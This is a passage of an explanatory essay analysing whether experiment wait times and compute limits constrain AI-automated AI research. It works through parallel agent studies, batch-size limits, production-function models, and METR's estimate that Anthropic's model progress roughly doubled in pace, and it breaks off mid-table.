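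An added delay uses no GPU time, so this experiment would need much less compute than a comparison with real large-scale experiments. OpenRSI, a research community that is building a benchmark for AI research agents, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. The longest would take about 21 hours even on 1,000 GPUs. But unlike in a real eight-hour run, an agent that wastes a two-minute run with an artificial delay loses very little compute, even if it waits eight hours for the result. To account for this, the experimenters could give some agents a limited compute budget, deduct from it as if each run had used GPUs for the whole delay, and compare those agents with others that face the same delay without the deductions.

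## Can parallel runs or more compute replace the wait?

Parallel runs and more compute can replace only part of the wait. Parallel runs bring more results per day and extra processors can shorten a run, but an experiment that builds on an earlier one still can't start until the earlier one ends. If AI multiplied research labour by ten and compute stayed the same, most of the formulas people use for this question imply that progress would be about two to four times faster. Their estimates differ much more for a thousandfold increase in labour.

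### Eighty runs a day, one step a day

Suppose again that an experiment takes an hour of hands-on work and then runs for 24 hours. A researcher who does not wait for results can launch eight runs in an eight-hour working day. An AI that works ten times faster takes six minutes for each and can launch 80, but it needs 80 machines to run them instead of eight. With only eight machines, it will finish no more experiments than the researcher.

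With enough machines, researchers can run ten times as many experiments per day. But when each experiment depends on the result of the last, they can still complete only about one a day, because the time per cycle falls only from 25 hours to 24.1.

Parallel runs are enough when a researcher can list the experiments in advance, such as trying 80 combinations of hyperparameters, removing the parts of a model one at a time to see which matter, or repeating a run to measure noise. Experiments need to run one after another when each result changes what is worth testing next, as when someone traces the cause of a failed run or refines a new design. Separate sequences of experiments can still run in parallel. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents formed separate teams for a language model's design, its training schedule and its optimizer, and the three teams ran five-minute experiments at the same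 time.

Many projects consist of successive steps that each take many runs. Suppose a project needs ten improvements, one after another, and each change tested has a one in 20 chance of being the next improvement. With eight runs a day, the chance of finding it on any given day is 34%, so the project takes about 30 days on average. With 80 runs a day, the chance is 98% and the project takes just over ten days, so ten times as many runs make it about three times faster. Another tenfold increase, to 800 runs a day, would save only about four hours, because each improvement would still take at least a day.

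### How well do parallel agents work?

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested parallel agents on 30 data-science competitions. According to the paper, an agent that waits for each run to finish can test only about one to 20 programs a day on tasks with heavy computation. The system gives each agent its own GPU. Whenever an agent is free, the system gives it an earlier program to improve, usually one of the best so far. With eight GPUs, the system tested programs about eight times as fast as with one.

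Each score in the table is the average percentage of human entrants that the system would have beaten. In the last row, the agents started every attempt afresh, without seeing earlier programs.

| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, building on earlier programs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, starting afresh | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

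Eight GPUs did at least as well in three hours as one GPU did in 24, with the same total computation, so parallel work replaced nearly all of the wait in this case. This was possible only because individual runs could finish within three hours. The agents that started afresh improved quickly, then levelled off at about the score a single GPU eventually reached, so the larger system's lasting advantage came from building on earlier results.

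Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the scores of systems with one, two, four and eight agents. With N agents and t hours, the score is

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

and the logarithms are to base 10. We can use it to ask how many agents would match the 24-hour score of eight agents in less time:

| Time allowed | Agents needed | Total GPU-hours |
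|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8 | 192 |
| 12 hours | 17 | about 200 |
| 6 hours | 47 | about 280 |
| 3 hours | 229 | about 690 |
| 1 hour | about 30,000 | about 30,000 |

Halving the time once takes almost no extra compute, but the compute needed rises steeply with each further halving. Every row after the first is extrapolated beyond the eight agents in the data, so the last rows show only the direction of the trend.

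Returns also diminished in other experiments as teams grew. In *Agensh* (2026), teams of agents had six hours to recreate the document converter pandoc. A single agent's program passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Larger teams were also faster. A team of eight had exceeded 30% by the 90-minute check and a team of 128 by the 30-minute check, so 16 times as many agents took about a third of the time. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites similar tests of Claude Opus 5.5 by Anthropic, in which scores rose by less and less as teams grew from one agent to a hundred.

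Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave one agent and a group of four separate agents the same total budget. The group did better on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, improving a language model that trains for five minutes, the average scores were the same. Even then, the group can shorten the wait, because four agents working at once can use up the budget in about a quarter of the time.

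An agent also has to manage its parallel runs. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their ResearchGym agent a tool for launching several jobs at once, its average score fell from 39% of the published methods' scores to 13%. The agent had only one GPU, so the tool gave it more jobs to track without adding computing power.

### Ways to shorten a run

The most direct way to shorten a training run is to use more processors, which lets a developer use larger batches and get through the data in fewer steps. Up to a point called the critical batch size, a model trained on a given amount of text reaches about the same loss whatever the batch size. Beyond that point, the extra examples in each batch improve each update to the model only slightly, so the model needs more text to reach the same loss.

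*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. Dividing D by the batch size gives the smallest number of steps. The last column below assumes two seconds per step.

| Training data | Critical batch size | Fewest steps | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|---|
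| 100 billion tokens | 3.4 million tokens | 30,000 | 16 hours |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10 million tokens | 100,000 | 2.3 days |
| 10 trillion tokens | 30 million tokens | 340,000 | 7.8 days |

The paper used the formula for up to 152 billion tokens, so the lower rows are extrapolations. If they are roughly right, 90-day frontier runs take far longer than this minimum, and developers could shorten them by using more GPUs. The bigger obstacle is that those GPUs would be unavailable for other experiments.

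The minimum is also not fixed. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size at many points during training. It began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. So they started a run with small batches and doubled the batch size twice during training. This run took 43% fewer steps than the original to train a 1-billion-parameter model, and reached a slightly better loss.

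A developer can also split each step across more GPUs without changing the batch. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) estimates from a simulation that using eight times as many GPUs would train a 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.7 times faster. The run would use about three times as many GPU-hours because the GPUs would spend more of their time exchanging data. Suppose the same ratio applied to a laboratory with eight GPUs and experiments that take 24 hours on one. It could run eight experiments side by side and get eight results a day, or put all eight GPUs on one experiment at a time and get a result about every nine hours. The second option produces about a third as many results but allows nearly three times as many experiments in sequence. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the simulated speedup from this method never exceeds 3.75 times, however many GPUs are added.

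Min found that larger batches can work less well than small ones when developers run out of new text and train on the same text repeatedly. The noisier corrections from small batches probably keep the model from memorising the text. Given enough time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with small batches on 16 GPUs reached a lower loss than one trained with larger batches on more GPUs. In an extreme extrapolation to a 70-billion-parameter model that reads 10 trillion tokens about 214 times, the near-optimal run would need only 6,144 GPUs but take 22.6 years.

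Early stopping mostly saves GPU-hours and does little to shorten the wait for the best result. Suppose an AI launches 80 day-long runs on one GPU each, keeps the best 20 after three hours, and keeps the best five after 12. The runs use 480 GPU-hours instead of 1,920, but the best run still takes 24 hours to finish. The AI can use the freed GPUs to test more ideas, or start the next round early if the partial results are convincing enough. Faster training code shortens every run, including the best one.

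The time before training begins can also matter. In 2024, Meta described how it had reduced its "time to first batch", the delay between submitting a job and the first data entering the model. The delay includes checking the settings, preparing the data and queueing for machines. Testing an improvement on engineers' real jobs could take days or weeks, so Meta built a tool called AI Lab that runs smaller versions of common jobs with and without a proposed change, often in less than ten minutes. Engineers used these tests to refine a version of the Python programming language that loads pieces of software only when a program needs them. They found, for example, that formatting data as readable text took up to 10% of the running time. The repeated testing doubled the original gain and cut the delay by up to 40%.

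Meta did not publish the delay in minutes. If it were 20 minutes, a 40% cut would save eight minutes, which is more than a quarter of the total wait for a ten-minute run but about half a percent for a 24-hour run. The cut would help with long runs mainly when a job crashes on its first batch, because the engineer would find out sooner.

### Labour and compute in one formula

The arithmetic so far applies to single projects. To model a whole company, economists use a production function, a formula that predicts output from inputs. Here the output, Y, is the pace of improvement in AI software, and the inputs are research labour, R, and compute for experiments, C. All three are set to 1 today, so Y is the speedup relative to today.

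The simpler of two common formulas is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = R^a × C^(1−a)

If both inputs double, so does the output. If only labour grows, output still rises, by less each time but without any ceiling.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function adds a number, ρ, for how easily one input can take the place of the other:

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed at 1, Y has a ceiling of α^(1/ρ), however much labour is added. The formula for a single loop is the special case where ρ = −1 and α is the share of the loop spent waiting. If half the loop is spent waiting, α is 0.5 and the ceiling is 2, as before.

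Greenblatt's estimate, in the essay on Anthropic's Mythos model from Redwood Research, is a Cobb–Douglas function:

pace of AI R&D = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast everyone at the company works, with headcount fixed. If they all work ten times faster and compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers would not speed up, so overall progress would be about 2.7 times faster.

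The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, not a fit to data. He considers labour exponents as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range the tenfold case would give a gain of 2 to 5 times. He limits the formula to increases of less than about 30 times.

Ho and Whitfill derive a different exponent from spending in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In a competitive market, if a company divides its budget well, the share it spends on each input equals that input's exponent. They guess that leading AI companies spend between 59% and 75% of their research money on compute, so they set compute's exponent at about two thirds and labour's at one third. Ten times as much labour then makes research only 2.2 times faster. Some evidence supports this method, but it assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they want, and they can't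 buy employees who think ten times faster.

A tenfold increase in labour speeds up the loop with a 24-hour run by only 1.04 times, far less than either estimate. The two formulas account for researchers changing their experiments when compute is scarce. To run 80 experiments a day on machines that used to run eight, the AI has to make each one a tenth of the size. The gain then depends on how much the AI can learn about a large model from a smaller experiment.

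### Is there a ceiling on what labour can do?

The dispute over these formulas is mostly about whether AI could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If ρ is well below zero, a shortage of compute would stop the process early. Epoch AI raised this objection, using an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that ρ in AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0.

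The table shows what each view implies if compute stays fixed. The CES rows use α = 0.5.

| Formula | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop that is half waiting (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Manufacturing estimate (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Lower end of Davidson's range (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Ho and Whitfill's exponents | 2.2 | 10 | None |
| Greenblatt's exponents | 3.5 | 45 | None |

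The results differ by a factor of two for a tenfold increase in labour and by a factor of more than 20 for a thousandfold increase, although a thousandfold increase is far outside the range for which Greenblatt intended his formula. Observing AI companies today therefore reveals little about which formula will hold later, because a company with ten times the labour would look similar under most of them.

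Davidson's main argument against the manufacturing estimate is that its ceiling on the speedup is implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that unlimited numbers of extremely capable AI researchers could not speed up software progress even tenfold, given that they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the code. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of replacing a large experiment with a small one. He adds that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Those data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

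Better algorithms may also loosen the limit. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given ability, the same machines can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson points out that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict version of the sceptic's claim, but progress might still have been faster with more large experiments.

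In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result depended on how they measured compute. The companies used much more raw compute per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that limited compute would not put a ceiling on progress. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead, the elasticity was about zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of those experiments.

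The answer thus depends almost entirely on whether research needs compute or large experiments, and we can't tell which from the data. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

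Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. By an explosion he means software progress in under a year that is worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Ho and Whitfill are more doubtful. Most of their estimates of the returns to research are high enough for progress to feed on itself, but all fall too low if labour's exponent is only a third. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model in which bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

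### The slow-corporations argument

Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* avoids choosing a formula. The slow company, the ordinary one and the automated one all have the same total compute, 10 million H100-years:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
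| Ability | Median for a leading AI company | Usual mix | World's best |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers who are 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less, and he expects automation to bring at least a similar gain. Anyone who thinks automation would speed up research only slightly has to argue that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or explain why extra labour happens to stop helping at today's level.

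The argument deliberately leaves out waiting. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore that AutomatedCorp, with its 50 years, could run experiments that last for years, and to imagine instead that a five-year run on 50,000 H100s could finish in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million. This assumes that 50 times as many GPUs would make a run 50 times shorter, but in Min's simulation, eight times as many made it 2.7 times shorter. The argument is therefore about whether good researchers can make do with limited compute, and it cannot show that they can make do with slow results.

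Another objection is that companies already balance their spending between labour and compute. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of the water would produce much less, but one with a hundred times as much would hardly produce more. He is sceptical because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless. Some readers replied that researchers had years to adapt to this growth, and that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow with it. They also argued that SlowCorp would do badly partly because today's methods don't suit it. A company that had always had one week and enormous numbers of GPUs would have developed training runs that finish in a day, which would reduce both its handicap and the implied gain from automation.

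Greenblatt allows for the difficulty of coordinating large groups. He assumes that returns diminish much faster in the larger company, so cutting the staff by a factor of five slows progress about as much as multiplying the staff by 50 speeds it up. His estimate of a 20-fold total speedup is an intuition about companies that nobody has observed.

### Limits on working in parallel

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that most models of this kind have another flaw. In both Cobb–Douglas and CES, there is no limit to how fast research can go if labour and compute grow together. But a second research team is useful only if it does something different from the first, because making the same discovery twice is worth no more than making it once.

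Trammell therefore adds a third quantity, "parallelization technology", which means whatever lets people or AIs divide up research, share results and combine them. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and compute or the means of using them in parallel. Parallel work is limited partly because training runs and experiments contain steps that must happen in order, and partly because a million AI researchers would need as many different useful tasks. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

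The effect of automating research then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of explosive progress are unaffected. If it improves more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, but still faster than technology in general, explosive progress comes later. If it is slower still, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing it to accelerate. AIs may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read the same logs, but Trammell expects this to raise the limit rather than remove it.

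This account fits the evidence from agent teams. In *AIRA2*, agents gained much more from eight GPUs when they could build on one another's programs, and sharing programs is a simple form of parallelization technology. Trammell does not estimate how fast this technology improves, so the model shows that a delay is possible but not how long it would last.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

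Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the useful size of a group grows. *AIRA2* comes close to this test, but each extra agent came with an extra GPU, so its results do not separate the effect of labour from that of compute. A test of the production functions would have to add agents while keeping the total number of GPUs fixed.

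Ten agents are also not the same as one agent that works ten times faster. Experimenters could simulate the faster agent by making every run take ten times as long and giving an ordinary agent ten times as many days. Comparing its progress with that of ten ordinary agents with ordinary runs would show how much more the extra speed helps than the extra agents.

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Halving a researcher's compute should reduce their progress by about 27% with Greenblatt's exponents and 37% with Ho and Whitfill's, so the study would need many participants to tell the two apart. Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones. If they usually do, compute would be much less of a bottleneck. Only a few companies have enough compute to run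 that test at frontier scale.

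## What do the records of AI companies show?

AI companies can track how much code their staff write and how much compute their experiments use, which outsiders cannot easily see. Anthropic has published some of these figures, and METR spent eleven weeks examining others. The records show staff writing far more code and trying more ideas at once, and models improving about twice as fast as before. But the published figures do not include the length of a feedback loop before and after staff began using AI, so they cannot directly show how much slow experiments limited the speedup.

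### Code, staff estimates and compute

From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed about the same. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

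Some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other programs use its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Engineers can usually test such fixes without training a model, so this example is weak evidence about research that requires long training runs.

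In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Greenblatt, in his essay for Redwood Research, wrote that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic could do just as well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast, including in their meetings and thinking. He considered such a gain very unlikely.

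In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of how the company's staff used AI. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Anthropic published figures on compute in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their R&D is done by AI, how they divide their compute, and how well people oversee AI agents. One reason for including compute is that outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). From July 13 to 20, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and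 safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

We can't tell from these two percentages whether AI led Anthropic to run more experiments, or larger ones. For that, we would need its total R&D compute over time, broken down by the size of the run. Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. But both companies' totals include spending on things other than experiments.

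### From eight times the code to a research speedup

In July 2026, Kwa, the first author of METR's task-horizon study, estimated how much producing eight times as much code would speed up research overall. He presented the conclusion as his own and noted that others at METR disagreed.

Kwa starts with a Cobb–Douglas function for one researcher. The inputs are code and everything else the researcher produces, and the exponent for code is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time, and AI did not help with the rest, then

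researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

To get from researchers to R&D, he uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and holds compute constant:

R&D speedup = 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

The result depends on the assumption that coding takes half the time, which is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. If coding took a third of the time, the uplift would be 2 and the R&D speedup 1.46. If it took two thirds, the uplift would be 4 and the speedup 2.14.

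The uplift depends much less on how easily extra code can replace other work. It is 2.75 if code is a poor substitute and 3.07 if it is a very good one. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time away from coding, so each hour of coding must have become more than 20 times as productive for them to have produced eight times the code. If it is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and an hourly gain of about four times is enough.

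If extra code could not replace any other work, a researcher who used to spend half the time coding could at most double the amount of code, even if coding became instant. The other half of the job would set the limit, as in Amdahl's law. An eightfold rise in useful code therefore rules out the strictest version of that limit for a researcher's own work. It doesn't rule out a strict limit from waiting for experiments, because Kwa's model accounts for working hours but not the time a run takes.

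Kwa gives several reasons to doubt that all the extra code is useful. One is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, finished tasks had 1.83 times as many added lines when developers could use AI (the central estimate, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold.

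Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that, though the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones.

Another reason for doubt is that some of the code is barely worth having. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete rework of a project's statistics for a single check. AI may make such work more than 20 times faster, but the work may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun. They can easily misjudge whether this helps. The developers in METR's trial, for example, believed AI had sped them up when it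 had slowed them down.

Kwa also considers a model where AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. If each kind used to take half of all coding time, low-stakes code would have become about 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.49. The table applies Greenblatt's exponent to the uplifts from several of Kwa's cases:

| Assumption | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup with the same compute |
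|---|---|---|
| All code is alike | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI speeds up high-stakes code less | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.59 to 1.71 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.40 to 1.50 |
| All code is alike, and AI makes other work 1.3 times faster | 3.22 | 1.90 |

Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, which would make R&D about 1.7 times as fast. The true figure could be below this range if the code is barely useful, or above it if the gains outside coding are larger. With this exponent, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of R&D.

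Only the second step of the calculation includes experiments, and it measures them by the compute they use. The exponent of 0.55 would therefore be the same for a laboratory that ran a thousand one-hour experiments as for one that ran ten 100-hour experiments on the same machines.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

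*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also offered benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speedup from AI and forecasts for a future model. But the evaluators could not freely explore the company's systems or its unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

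The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
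| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old pace. The estimate is lower when all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

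The estimate also depends on the internal models. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 before METR added the most recent ones. With only public models, he writes, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. A jump could come from one large training run or one good idea, while we would expect a lasting increase in pace if AI were speeding up research generally.

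The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind of research AI agents have done best. Work without a clear score may have sped up less.

METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration under way by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Cotra points out that the reasons for crediting AI are not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic remained unsure about it. Outside readers can partly check the rise in AECI, but they have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust.

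Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up research moved towards a factor of two during 2026. In April the company said the effect was well short of that, and in August it said research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's calculation that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

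These differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about this level. The threshold is met when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI doing AI research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it might imminently meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

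### AI or extra compute?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that if AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Larger training runs account for part of the improvement in models, so progress in algorithms would have to speed up by perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. That progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments follows its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra widens the range for that speedup to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, which implies that researchers would have become 4 to 9 times as productive.

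She then allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates an uplift of around 10. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12, but such reports have the same weaknesses as the March poll.

Tadepalli questions the assumption about compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has more ideas to test, so it should want more machines to test them on. In Greenblatt's formula, the benefit of one more unit of R&D compute is proportional to

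(labour/compute)^0.55

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, an extra GPU becomes about 46% more valuable. As the company adds GPUs, the value of an extra one falls, and it returns to its old level when compute has doubled too. If GPUs cost the same as before, the company does best to stop adding them at that point.

Doubling labour while keeping compute the same makes research about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that doubling in speed and compute 45%. Tadepalli divides METR's 80% in these proportions, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra R&D compute. The other 20% is unexplained.

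The same reasoning weakens Cotra's estimate. Suppose progress in algorithms became 2.5 times as fast, and labour and experiments matter equally. AI must then have multiplied labour by 6.25 if compute stayed the same, but by only 2.5 if compute grew by the same factor as labour. The lower figure equals Kwa's central estimate from code alone, although it makes no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. A measured doubling in the pace of capabilities could therefore mean that researchers are a few times as productive or ten times as productive.

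Tadepalli's result depends on how much R&D compute Anthropic added, which he infers from what a well-run company would do. You's figures show that total spending on compute has grown enormously, but it was already growing fast before October 2025, and steady growth does not by itself explain why progress became faster. To explain that, compute for experiments would have to have grown faster than before or taken a larger share of the total. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its R&D compute for each month since 2024.

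Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists the weak points Tadepalli discusses. The main one is that extra compute probably becomes more expensive as a company uses more of it. Anthropic must either buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute, and AI accounts for more of the effect the two share. For AI to account for 80% of that effect, though, the cost of an additional unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute.

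Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its compute. In that case, AI would reach the same 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds such a slow adjustment hard to believe, because he expects frontier companies to reconsider their compute allocation every month.

The split depends on the exponent for labour. If labour mattered far more than compute, AI would account for most of the acceleration even if compute grew at the same rate. Tadepalli argues that spending suggests compute matters more, since AI companies appear to spend less on staff than on R&D compute. With Ho and Whitfill's labour exponent of one third, AI's share of the acceleration would fall to about 27%.

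Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought extra GPUs only because AI had given it more experiments to run, METR could reasonably credit AI with the results of those experiments. Tadepalli counts the GPUs separately because a rule that limited R&D compute would prevent that part of the gain. The distinction also affects Anthropic's threshold, which excludes acceleration that comes from more compute.

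### What researchers say about the bottleneck

In METR's interviews, one Anthropic researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said AI let them try many more experiments at the same time. A third said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

The first two remarks are about throughput, so they don't show that any single result arrives sooner. The third suggests that compute already limits at least some people's work.

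METR nevertheless saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute for the next 12 months. Tadepalli accepts this and attributes it to the company's ability to keep adding compute. A researcher can be short of GPUs while the company as a whole keeps accelerating, as long as the supply grows quickly enough. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how firm METR's conclusion is.

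The researchers whom Forethought interviewed were more worried about compute, but they were asked about a more extreme case, an imaginary company with 900 times its normal amount of thinking. An uplift of 3 or even 10 puts much less pressure on the supply of GPUs, so Anthropic's experience so far is consistent with their prediction but doesn't test it.

Anthropic writes that its staff now produce far more ideas, plans and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue, and that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still requires compute. If researchers propose ideas faster than the company can test them, they may wait longer for machines, so AI could increase the latency of an experiment even as it shortens the work of preparing one.

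Owen's 2024 interviews, in which researchers described spending much of their time on coding and debugging, suggest why small experiments should gain the most. Take a method that needs five rounds of debugging, as one participant expected, and suppose each round takes 30 minutes of work and AI cuts that to three:

| Time for each test | Five rounds without AI | Five rounds with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
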